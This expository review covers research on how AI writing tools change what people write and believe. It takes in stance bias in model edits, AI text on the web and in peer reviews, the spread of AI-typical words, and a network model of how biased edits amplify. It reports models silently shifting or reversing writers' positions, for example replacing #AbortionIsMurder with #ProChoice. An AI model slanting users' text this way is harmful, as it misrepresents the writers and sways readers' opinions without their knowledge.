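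The researchers also asked each model to write its own statement on every topic, beginning "I believe that". The opinions in these statements had a correlation of 0.41 with the bias in the edits, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. A model's stated opinions are therefore a weak guide to how it will edit. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable, but their edits shifted the text against it.

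### Edits that reversed the writer's side

The main analysis leaves out every edit that moved a post across the midpoint between against and in favour, because Tsirtsis and colleagues reasoned that people would be unlikely to share a post that contradicted their views. The headline results therefore cover only posts that became more or less emphatic on the same side.

The appendix reports the reversals separately. These are the rates for improved Twitter posts from Gemma 3 12B and from GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model in the test that isn't free to download:

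| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

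Some of these reversals must be mistakes by the classifier, which was least accurate on feminism, at about 82%. The researchers used only posts whose original side the classifier had identified correctly, but it could still misread the edited version. But random mistakes would occur in both directions, and nearly all of the reversals on feminism went the same way.

Several of the edits clearly reversed the writer's position. One post mocked the United Nations with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral 3 8B took the sarcasm literally. Its version cited new research on thinning Arctic ice and ended with #ClimateAction, and the score rose from 0.207 to 0.974. In another case, Llama 3.1 8B replaced the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder with #ProChoice, which sarcasm can't explain.

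A writer would probably notice either change, but a model that sometimes reverses a post may also weaken other posts in ways that are harder to spot. The researchers found that reversals tended to go in the same direction as the smaller shifts. When they put the reversals back into the analysis, the overall pattern stayed the same.

### More uniform prose from the same content

The most reassuring evidence about meaning comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025). *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. The study covers more than 880,000 texts, but the models rewrote only about 10,000 of them. About 778,000 served mainly to track changes in public writing.

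For the main editing test, the researchers took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them with everyday requests, such as asking the model to rephrase the text, improve its clarity or use the best syntax and grammar. The researchers scored each text for complexity, based on features such as the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically related words.

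Rewriting reduced the *variance* of these scores, a measure of how widely they spread, by 21% to 50% where the change was statistically significant, which means the texts became more alike in complexity. The paper gives detailed results for 12 combinations of model, request and type of text. Variance fell significantly in ten of them, and in another it fell by an amount that could be due to chance. In the last, abstracts that Llama had rewritten for syntax and grammar, variance rose by about 23%.

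The content seems to have changed much less. The researchers compared the embeddings of each original and its rewrite, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated how similar the information was, with an average rating of 2.97 out of 3.

Sourati and colleagues found a similar loss of variety outside the laboratory, in a larger set of texts. They tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts by month from 2018, and used software to estimate how many were AI-generated. After ChatGPT launched, the variance in complexity fell in all three. It had already been falling among the abstracts, but then fell nearly three times as fast.

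The researchers tested whether the share of AI-generated text in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. These results don't prove causation, since something else could have changed both. The Reddit result may also be fragile, because each prediction uses up to 20 months of history from a series of only 83 months. The rewriting test is better evidence that AI can cause the effect, because the model is the only difference between the two versions.

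### Traces of the author

People's wording also gives clues about who they are. Sourati and colleagues gathered speeches by members of the US Congress, student essays, reactions to news articles and Facebook posts, along with facts about the writers such as age, party or personality scores. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, then applied the classifiers to versions the models had rewritten.

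The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by about 0.06 on average. The score for political party fell from 0.664 to 0.591, still above the 0.490 expected from guessing. This drop will be unwelcome to psychologists who study language, though writers who want privacy may be glad of it.

The errors were also systematic. Rewriting made authors look older, more often male, less empathetic and more concerned with morality. The classifier often attributed rewritten speeches by Republicans to Democrats.

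The researchers traced some of the lost information to particular kinds of words. Men used fewer negative emotion words than women in the original speeches, with an effect size of 0.25, which shrank to 0.09 after rewriting. Other results are less convincing. The paper counts the link between extraversion and pronouns as lost, but the correlation was already tiny and fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, which took it below the threshold for statistical significance. Some links remained intact, including the one between neuroticism and negative emotion words.

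### Does the meaning survive?

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models alter the meaning of what people write, while Sourati and colleagues find that models preserve its core meaning. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the Sourati study, describes styles becoming more similar "without changing the overall meaning". The conflict is a little surprising because both teams rely heavily on embeddings.

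Part of the difference between the two studies comes from their tasks. In Sourati's study, models were asked to reword a text. In Abdulhai's, they usually also had an expert's criticisms to address, and two of the five instructions called for new material.

The teams also measured different things. Sourati's team measured how close each new version was to its original, while Abdulhai's compared the size of the models' shifts with the students' and checked whether they pointed the same way. Both findings can be true, because every essay in a collection could stay close to its original and still move slightly in the same direction as the others.

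Neither method was designed to detect a change in the writer's position. An embedding reflects topic, vocabulary and tone, and a single word can reverse an argument while leaving most of these unchanged. The parent's post about AI at school and its more confident version both mention AI, pupils and a trial in one class, so their embeddings would probably be close, although only the original makes the trial a condition. A similarity of 0.95 is therefore hard to interpret without a benchmark, such as the score for a sentence and its opposite.

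An embedding can also move a long way when the writer's view hasn't changed, for example if a model removes every "I" and adds formal adjectives. On average, the models in Abdulhai's study cut pronouns and added adjectives, which could explain much of the shared direction on the map.

A stance classifier, such as the one Tsirtsis and colleagues built, comes closer to answering the question because it labels a text as for or against a position. But it learns from examples of each side's writing, so it can mistake style for opinion. If the training posts in favour of feminism were, on average, more polished than those against it, polishing any post would make the classifier rate it as more favourable to feminism, even if the argument didn't change.

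In one published example, a post wryly complained that wanting a better world "makes me ugly", with the hashtag #feminist. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it to describe the writer as "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965. The writer was plainly a feminist in both versions, but the rewrite lost the irony. In another example, a post about Christ's sacrifice became longer and more devout, and the classifier recorded stronger opposition to atheism, although neither version mentions atheism.

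The researchers checked that their scores respond to content. When they added conservative viewpoints to Gemma's hidden instructions, its push in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. Their abortion classifier also worked nearly as well on Twitter posts when they built it from the single-sentence arguments, so it doesn't depend entirely on the format of the text. These checks make it unlikely that style explains the whole effect, but they can't show how much of it style does explain. Sourati's result for Republican speeches is open to the same doubt, because that classifier may have detected Democratic-sounding prose without any change in the policies the speaker defended.

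These three studies made little use of human readers, who can tell irony from conviction and notice a missing condition, but are slow and expensive and tend to disagree with one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not use human readers to judge the edits, but suggest doing so in future work. The only readers in Sourati's check of meaning were four members of the team. They judged whether the information was similar, which is a looser test than asking whether the opinion was similar, because a text can keep all of its information and still sound much more certain.

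Röttger's experiment gives better evidence on this point. Readers' impressions of the writers shifted moderately even when a model had only edited a finished paragraph. This result is consistent with both high embedding similarity and a real shift in expressed opinion.

Even a reader can report only what a text conveys, not what its author meant it to convey. A stronger test would ask authors to write down their position, then ask strangers to infer it from the original and from the edited version. It could also include edits by human copyeditors told to polish the style and leave the argument alone. If those edits also raised the classifier's scores, the scores would reflect polish.

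The evidence so far suggests that models usually keep the topic and most of the information when they edit, but sometimes change how firmly a text takes a position, and occasionally which position it takes. The examples show that these changes happen, and the reversals go mostly in one direction, which suggests that they aren't random. It is still uncertain how often such changes happen in ordinary use.

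### Small and superseded models

None of the three studies covers the leading models of late 2026, and many of the models they tested are older or smaller than the ones people now use. The three models Sourati tested had all been replaced by the time the study appeared in the journal. Most of the models in Tsirtsis's test are small enough to run on a single powerful computer, and Abdulhai's team chose the cheaper versions of commercial models.

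Newer models may well do better. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the meaning of far fewer Twitter posts than Gemma, and a stronger model should be less likely to miss a sarcastic hashtag. Karpo and Chernodub also included larger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, in their test of overcorrection, and found that precise instructions prevented many unnecessary edits.

But Luna's advantage was smaller when it drafted posts from single-sentence arguments. It turned 20.8% of the arguments against gun control into posts in favour of it, compared with 15.4% for Gemma 3 27B, a free model from an earlier generation.

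## Usage records and changes in public writing

The effect of such edits on public writing depends on how often people ask for them. The most detailed public records cover ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. They also used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic.

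### More requests to change text than to create it

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, United Nations University's summary of the study. Writing accounted for 24% of all messages, or roughly 600 million a day, and 40% of work messages. Its share of all messages had fallen from 36%, but total use was growing so fast that the number of writing requests may well have risen.

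In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, and in the other third they asked for new text. In Röttger's experiment, drafting changed readers' impressions about twice as much as editing did, so the more common kind of request may also distort less. But the two-thirds includes translation, which replaces every word, critique, which may replace none, and a group labelled argument or summary generation. The share of requests for ordinary rewriting must therefore be smaller.

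The study left out business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who hadn't logged in. It also couldn't cover phone keyboards or Gmail, where suggestions appear without a request. It counted what people asked for, but not how much of the result they sent to anyone.

Newer figures are consistent with this but less detailed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion users and still lists writing among the three leading uses. Creating written and visual material remained the largest category of work use in early 2026, though its share was falling, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling and research organization, provides a rough check independent of OpenAI's data. Its February survey of 5,119 American adults found that 38% of those with jobs used chatbots for tasks at work.

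### Signs of AI on one web page in ten

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), also a Pew study, looked for AI text on public web pages. It used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the web about once a month. The researchers drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and the researchers counted every page that scored 0.2 or more.

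In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached that score. Many of the rest were older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and they aren't a random selection. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% for newly published websites, using a different archive. AI text was most common on commercial sites. In 2026 the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages and 5% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu or .gov pages.

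The researchers also counted some habits of style that AI models favour. These were em dashes, Oxford commas (the comma before "and" in a list), the construction "it's not just X, it's Y", and a list of 27 words and phrases that included "delve", "tapestry", "pivotal", "showcase" and "vibrant". The counts cover only pages dated after ChatGPT's release:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | 2026 |
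|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed words and phrases | 11.94 | 21.42 | 25.66 | 24.79 | 26.02 |
| Oxford commas | 34.04 | 42.57 | 46.25 | 48.35 | 55.51 |
| Em dashes | 5.79 | 4.20 | 5.32 | 6.30 | 11.19 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 1.88 | 1.90 | 2.52 | 2.36 |

Bestvater and colleagues report that use of the listed words more than doubled. Nearly all of that rise had happened by early 2024, but the share of flagged .com pages more than doubled after that. Em dash use barely changed until 2025, then rose sharply. Word counts are therefore a poor measure of how much AI text there is, perhaps because writing patterns differ between generations of models.

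The early 2023 figures are also an unreliable starting point because they can include only dated pages from the first few months after ChatGPT's release, which must be a small group. Measured from late 2023, the listed words rose by about a fifth. The list also includes everyday words such as "key" and "significant", and the combined count can't show which words account for the increase.

These counts also don't show that anyone's writing habits changed. A company that fills its site with generated product descriptions raises every count in the table, even if people on the web write the same way as before.

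### How far to trust a detector

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022. Most of those must be false alarms, since ChatGPT did not yet exist. At the same error rate, about one in ten of the pages it flagged in July 2026 would also be false alarms, too few to explain the overall rise.

The detector's errors matter more where it flags few pages. It flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages before ChatGPT, so perhaps half of the 1% it flagged in 2026 are mistakes. In 2026 it flagged 0.76% of .gov pages, or five of 669.

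As a check, the researchers ran 62,370 pages through the same company's commercial detector, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Chance alone would produce high agreement, because most pages show no sign of AI. Two detectors that each flagged one page in 20 at random would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both detectors flagged a similar number of pages, each flagged only about six in ten of the pages the other did.

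The two detectors' totals were reasonably close, but the researchers had chosen the 0.2 threshold to make them agree. Totals like these can be used to track a trend, but not to determine whether a particular student or colleague used AI.

The error rate may also have changed since 2022. If people pick up phrases from AI and use them in their own prose, a detector could flag more of the text they wrote without it. Testing the detector on pages from before ChatGPT can't measure how often that happens.

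### Peer reviews with an AI's reasons

Peer reviews are more informative than web pages, because each contains a judgment and a score as well as prose. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, publishes the reviews of papers submitted to it. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) analysed about 70,000 reviews for the 2026 conference. The 21% estimate comes from Pangram, which sells the detector, and Pew's study also used a Pangram detector, so the two aren't independent evidence.

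AI had entered peer review well before then. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that models had substantially modified or produced between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four earlier AI conferences. This estimate is a share of text and Emi's is a share of reviews, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

Abdulhai and colleagues used the detector's results to find about 9,000 papers that had one review apparently written by a person and one apparently by a model. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI users gave higher scores because they received better papers. The abstract reports that the AI reviews' scores were a full point higher, but the averages in the results are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3.

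Human and AI reviews differed more in their reasons than in their scores. GPT-4o labelled the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviews were 32% more likely than AI reviews to mention clarity as a strength and 58% more likely to mention it as a weakness. AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability, or whether a method would still work on larger problems.

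These differences could come from the reviewers as well as the software. Reviewers who have a model write their review may be busier, less expert or more generous than those who write their own. Abdulhai and colleagues describe AI-generated reviews as prohibited, which would make the reviewers who used them an unusual group. But ICLR says its policy required reviewers who used a language model to disclose it and take responsibility for the output.

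Other researchers have had models review papers directly, without a human reviewer. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave a set of ICLR papers an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and two other models gave 7.9. If the reviewers in Abdulhai's sample had copied a model's score, the gap should have been far larger than 0.3. The reviewers may have used models or instructions that produced lower scores. A simpler explanation is that many chose the score themselves and had the model write the reasons. In that case, the reasons given to rejected authors would have had little to do with the decision.

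It is less clear which criteria AI favours. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares human reviews of 300 ICLR submissions with reviews by three models and also finds a difference in emphasis. But in this study, the human reviewers more often raised computational efficiency, which is closely related to scalability, while the models more often criticised papers for comparing their method with too few alternatives. The emphasis probably depends on the model, the instructions and how researchers label the comments.

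A randomized experiment can account for differences between reviewers, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes one at ICML, another large machine learning conference. The quality of the reviews is still hard to judge, because ICML's rating scale required senior reviewers to give the lowest grade to any review that appeared to come entirely from a language model. A low rating could therefore reflect suspicion of AI rather than a fault in the review's content.

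### "Delve" in unscripted speech

Software can add words to a written text that aren't in the writer's own vocabulary. It can do this less easily in speech. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in conference talks as well as in the abstracts of papers. But academics often read from notes, and a model may have helped write those.

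Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to avoid this problem by studying podcasts. Their data, since extended to April 2026, cover 824,634 episodes that software had classified as unscripted conversation. To identify the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, they had GPT models polish human texts and recorded which words became more frequent. "Delve" ranked at or near the top.

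They then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. For this they used a *synthetic control*, a set of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that their combined use had followed the same trend as "delve" before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the estimate. The rise was 31% in business podcasts and 9% in a sample of all topics, while in sports podcasts the word became slightly less common.

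Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell below the estimate, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in the general sample. By then the word had become notorious as a sign of AI, and newer GPT models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it. Other words typical of ChatGPT, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their estimates. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common and 8 less common, although only 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls were statistically clear.

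"Vaccine" surged with the pandemic, and "prompt" spread because people had begun writing prompts, but "meticulous" has no such link to the news. Repeating the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in various earlier months showed no comparable change, so a slow drift in the language is an unlikely explanation. But the podcasts don't show which speakers used ChatGPT, and some may have picked up "delve" from an article or a colleague.

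To test whether a chatbot can pass on words directly, the researchers had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

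The effect was large, and random assignment rules out a prior preference for the chatbot's words. Yakura and colleagues conclude that the words had become part of the participants' active vocabulary, but three minutes is a short test of that. The participants were also describing the pictures for an imagined future player, so it made sense to keep a word that had just worked. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree.

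### From vocabulary to opinion

A podcast host can switch from "explore" to "delve" without changing their mind about anything. Yakura and colleagues ask whether ways of thinking might spread from chatbots as words do, but they don't have the data to test this. Pew's word counts and the falling variety that Sourati's team found in public writing also don't show whether people's thinking changed. The experiments with slanted suggestions, by contrast, measured participants' opinions as well as their wording.

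Political speeches should be more revealing than podcasts because they usually take a position, though the evidence so far is thin. Abdulhai and colleagues write that language models generated speeches in the UK Parliament, but they cite a September 2025 article in *The Independent* whose headline reports only an accusation against Labour MPs.

Even a clear rise in phrases typical of AI in the parliamentary record would be hard to interpret. MPs often read out speeches that their staff have drafted, so a phrase might come from a staff member's software without the MP knowing. Researchers could compare a politician's speeches with their votes to see whether the speeches had changed while the votes had not. But MPs usually vote with their party, so their votes could stay the same even if their views had changed.

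## Why suggestions might change minds, and how small shifts could spread

The experiments with slanted autocomplete found that people's own opinions moved, but they didn't isolate the cause. The suggestions may have given writers new arguments or interrupted their own line of thought. Writers may also have deferred to a tool that sounded expert, inferred their view from what they had just written, or forgotten which ideas came from the software.

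Three results help distinguish between these explanations. In Williams-Ceci's first experiment, a fixed list of arguments changed people's views less than autocomplete did, and people who accepted none of the suggested words changed their views too, as Dolan reports. In the social media experiment, posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence.

### New arguments and familiar ones

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect. When people write together and one persuades the other, opinions tend to change gradually, so the posts should have drifted further towards the assistant's side as its arguments accumulated. Instead, the effect was about the same throughout. But a suggestion could appear at the writer's first pause, and one good argument may be enough, so new information could have had its effect early. This evidence also concerns the opinions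 in the posts, which moved more than the opinions people held afterwards.

People who accepted no suggestions could still have learned something by reading them. The fixed list is a bigger problem for this explanation, because it also supplied arguments but had less effect.

Many of the suggestions probably reminded writers of things they already knew. One person whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment, "all of which we know are real issues". A writer who answers a survey a few minutes later may still have those problems in mind, and their answer may change back once they think of the benefits again.

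### A source that sounds expert

In the social media experiment, 84% of the people who agreed with the assistant said it was knowledgeable and had expertise. Only 15% of those who disagreed with it said it wasn't knowledgeable and lacked expertise. One of Bhat's interviewees said the suggestions sounded like they were written by someone who had researched the topic. Another read each suggestion in full until about the fourth sentence, then started pressing Tab without reading to the end.

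Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, separated a source's reputation from the content of its answers. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw another answer and could change their own. The researchers varied both where that answer came from and where participants thought it came from, with 50 people in each group. The table gives the share of disagreements in which people switched to the other answer:

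| Real source of the answers | Participants believed it was an AI | Participants believed it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Other people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

People deferred two to three times as often when they thought they were dealing with an AI. That may be sensible when the task is averaging faces, which has a correct answer and which a computer could well do better. It is harder to define expertise on whether social media is good for society. Deference also can't easily explain why autocomplete had more effect than a list of the AI's arguments, unless people didn't know the list came from an AI. Deference may strengthen autocomplete's effect, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

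### Reading instead of thinking

Bhat and colleagues argue that suggestions change the order of the steps in writing. Without autocomplete, a writer searches their memory for something to say and then puts it into words. With it, a sentence appears while they are still searching, and they stop to judge it. One interviewee, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." They also tried typing fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

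A writer who sees a suggestion asks "Do I agree with this?" instead of "What do I think about this?", which is much harder to answer. Several interviewees accepted a suggested sentence because it didn't contradict what they meant to say. They then added an example from their own lives, which made the finished passage personal even though its subject came from the assistant.

In the social media experiment, people with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They spent roughly 110 seconds not typing while suggestions were on their screens. Bhat and colleagues estimated that the pauses of people writing alone would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds. People with the assistant probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions.

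Interruption could explain all three results. A list that people read beforehand doesn't interrupt them as they write. Writers who reject every suggestion have still stopped to consider each one. The first suggestion can also appear before a writer has finished the first sentence.

However, this explanation accounts better for what people wrote about than for what they came to believe. Two interviewees disliked their assistant's position and argued against it, so they wrote about its topics without adopting its view. The interviews also depend on people's accounts of their own thoughts, although replays of the sessions helped them remember. A better test would interrupt some writers with neutral sentences and others with slanted ones, at the same moments.

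### Believing what one has written

According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory*, people partly work out their own attitudes by looking at their behavior, as an observer would. They rely on this most when their feelings are weak or unclear. The parent on the school forum might post "Let's embrace it!" and, when someone later asks their opinion, conclude that they must be quite keen on AI in schools.

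Jakesch and colleagues consider this plausible, and add that even people with settled views can change them after stating the opposite view. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, Williams-Ceci's team gives a similar explanation, which is that users effectively write the biased view themselves.

The theory explains why a list of arguments had less effect, since people who read the list weren't making the arguments themselves. It less easily explains the results for people who accepted no suggestions, because they had no suggested sentences from which to infer a view. But they may have written their own sentences on the assistant's themes and drawn conclusions from those.

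The failed warnings also count somewhat against the theory. It predicts that people should infer little about their own views from behaviour that has an obvious outside cause. For example, an actor who praises a shampoo in an advertisement needn't conclude that it is good. Learning that the tool was biased should therefore have weakened the inference, yet the shift stayed the same size. A defender of the theory could answer that writers didn't see the tool as the cause. Bhat's interviewees insisted that they could reject or change any suggestion, and one who noticed moving away from a neutral position was comfortable with the shift for that reason.

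### Forgetting where an idea came from

People sometimes remember an idea but forget its source, and mistake it for their own. Psychologists call this *cryptomnesia*, and it can lead to unintentional plagiarism. A writer who makes this mistake has no reason to be suspicious of the idea.

Forgetting where an idea came from probably isn't needed to explain a shift that appears within minutes. Several of Bhat's interviewees, who spoke straight after writing, could name ideas they would not have had alone, and one gave misinformation and hate speech as examples. Forgetting may matter more after a few weeks, when the writer remembers the argument but not the grey text that introduced it. Researchers could test this by later showing writers a list of arguments and asking which ones they had thought of themselves.

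The most convincing account combines several of these explanations. Suggestions interrupt writers and make them consider the view suggested, and then either self-perception or simple reminding shifts their survey answers toward it. New information and deference probably contribute for some people. Jakesch and colleagues say that their experiment can't establish the mechanism, and later results narrow the possible explanations but don't settle which are correct.

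### A model of opinions in a network

These explanations all concern the writer, but edited posts also have readers. In a model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, a biased editing tool changes the opinions that users see in one another's posts. Those users then write their own posts, which the tool also edits.

The model extends one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, which has some support from experiments and real-world data. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, they form a new opinion by averaging two things: the opinion they started with and the opinions they perceive in other people's posts. In symbols, person *i* updates as follows:

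*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λᵢ *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *x*ᵢ(0) is the person's starting opinion, and λᵢ is their *stubbornness*, the weight they keep on that opinion. *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention they give to person *j*, and these shares add to 1. The last term, *y*ⱼ(*t*), is the opinion that *j*'s post conveys. Without AI, it equals *j*'s real opinion.

With AI, the tool changes *j*'s opinion before anyone sees it. The simplest version of the model uses a straight-line rule:

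*y* = *m x* + (1 − *m*) ν

The tool leaves an opinion at the *neutral point* ν unchanged and pulls every other opinion towards it. The *fidelity* *m* is the share of the writer's own position that the tool preserves. With *m* = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a post at 0.5 becomes 0.54, and one at 0.9 becomes 0.86. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the tool to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everybody and whose own opinion never changes.

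### Why the network can enlarge a bias

A few lines of algebra give the long-run effect on the average opinion if we assume that everyone is equally stubborn and that influence is balanced, so the attention each person receives also adds up to 1. Without AI, the average then stays at its starting value, *a*.

With AI, the average eventually settles at a value *A* that another round of updating leaves unchanged:

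*A* = λ*a* + (1 − λ)[*mA* + (1 − *m*)ν]

Moving the terms with *A* to the left gives:

*A*[1 − *m*(1 − λ)] = λ*a* + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)ν

The bracket on the left equals λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*). Subtracting *a* times that quantity from both sides, then dividing by it, gives the shift:

*A* − *a* = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)] × (1 − *m*)(ν − *a*)

The final part, (1 − *m*)(ν − *a*), is the *one-off bias*, the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once. The fraction before it is the amplification factor.

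Suppose λ = 0.3, *m* = 0.8, ν = 0.7 and the average opinion starts at 0.5. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The amplification factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.14), or about 1.59, so the long-run shift is about 0.064. After one round the average is only 0.528, because people keep part of their original view. The tool then edits the next posts, which start from 0.528, and the average rises to 0.544 and eventually to 0.564.

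Stubbornness makes a large difference. The following figures keep the other values the same:

| Stubbornness λ | Amplification factor | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.129 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.064 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.024 |

The network enlarges the bias only if *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With *m* = 0.8, stubbornness (λ) must be below about 0.44. Above that level, people's attachment to their first opinion shrinks the bias.

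A more faithful tool causes a smaller long-run shift, even though the network amplifies its bias more. If *m* rises to 0.95, the amplification factor rises to about 2.09, but the one-off bias falls to 0.01 and the long-run shift to 0.021.

### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues then dropped the simplifying conditions. They simulated a Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections, and replaced the straight-line rule with curves estimated from Gemma 3 12B's edits. At the start of each simulation, they randomly chose some users as AI adopters. Users varied slightly in stubbornness.

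In one set of simulations about abortion, 40% of users started out leaning in favour, and average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. As a larger share of users adopted AI, the average became more favourable, matching the direction of Gemma's edits. Across topics, a stronger editing bias generally went with a larger shift in the long-run average. Simulations on networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

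The researchers also varied stubbornness and the balance of starting opinions, and compared 60% adoption of the tool with none. In the most extreme case, the shift on abortion was 8.9 times the one-off bias. The effect was strongest when users were almost evenly divided and the tool favoured the slightly smaller side.

That figure is a ratio, so it can be large even if opinion moved little, as long as the one-off bias is small. In the straight-line version, people would have to give their original opinion less than about 10% of the weight to produce a factor of 8.9. The simulations follow different rules, but they also produced larger shifts when people were less stubborn.

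### What the simulations assume

In the main simulations, an adopter uses the tool for every post and never stops using it. Real users would use it for only some posts. In the worked example, if the tool edited a random tenth of all posts instead of every one, the long-run shift would fall from 0.064 to about 0.009.

Another version of the simulation let habits change, so that people with stronger opinions used AI less and people became less stubborn when others disagreed with them. The average opinion moved further in the tool's direction when opinionated users dropped AI more readily, and less far when people gave way more readily to disagreement. The main simulations suggest the opposite, because more adoption and less stubbornness increase the shift in them. The size of the effect therefore depends on details of behaviour that nobody has measured on a real platform.

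Readers in the model also take each edited post at face value. That is plausible when they don't suspect AI, since Röttger and colleagues found that such readers trusted AI-assisted text slightly more and were slightly more persuaded by it. Readers who recognized AI text might give it less weight, but to correct fully for the bias they would need to know its direction, which most people can't find out.

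Some simplifications could make the model overstate the effect. Its simulated people always move towards the opinions they read, whereas Bhat's two dissenting interviewees pushed back. The model also treats a classifier's score as the opinion a reader perceives. If part of the measured bias is a change in polish rather than opinion, the simulated network will spread a shift in opinion that real readers wouldn't have noticed.

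Another omission could make the model understate the effect. In the model, a writer's opinion changes only through other people's posts, never through the writer's own edited text, but the autocomplete experiments found that writing with a slanted tool also changes the writer's mind. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform, which could measure both kinds of influence.

### When people's judgements train the software

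The tool in that model never changes, but in practice developers train software on what people write and choose. A bias could then pass from people to software and back. Glickman and Sharot tested part of such a loop in their experiment with faces.

In one experiment, the first 50 participants judged whether groups of faces were more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but participants called 53% of them sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as sad. New participants called 49.9% of the groups sad before they saw any of the program's answers. Once they began working with the program, that figure averaged 56.3% across the rounds and reached 61.4% in the last one. They gave their own answer before seeing the program's each time, so they had learned its bias rather than just copied its answers.

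The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced a 3-point tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it labelled every group "sad". The random answers contained no other pattern to learn, so the best available strategy was to always choose the slightly more common answer.

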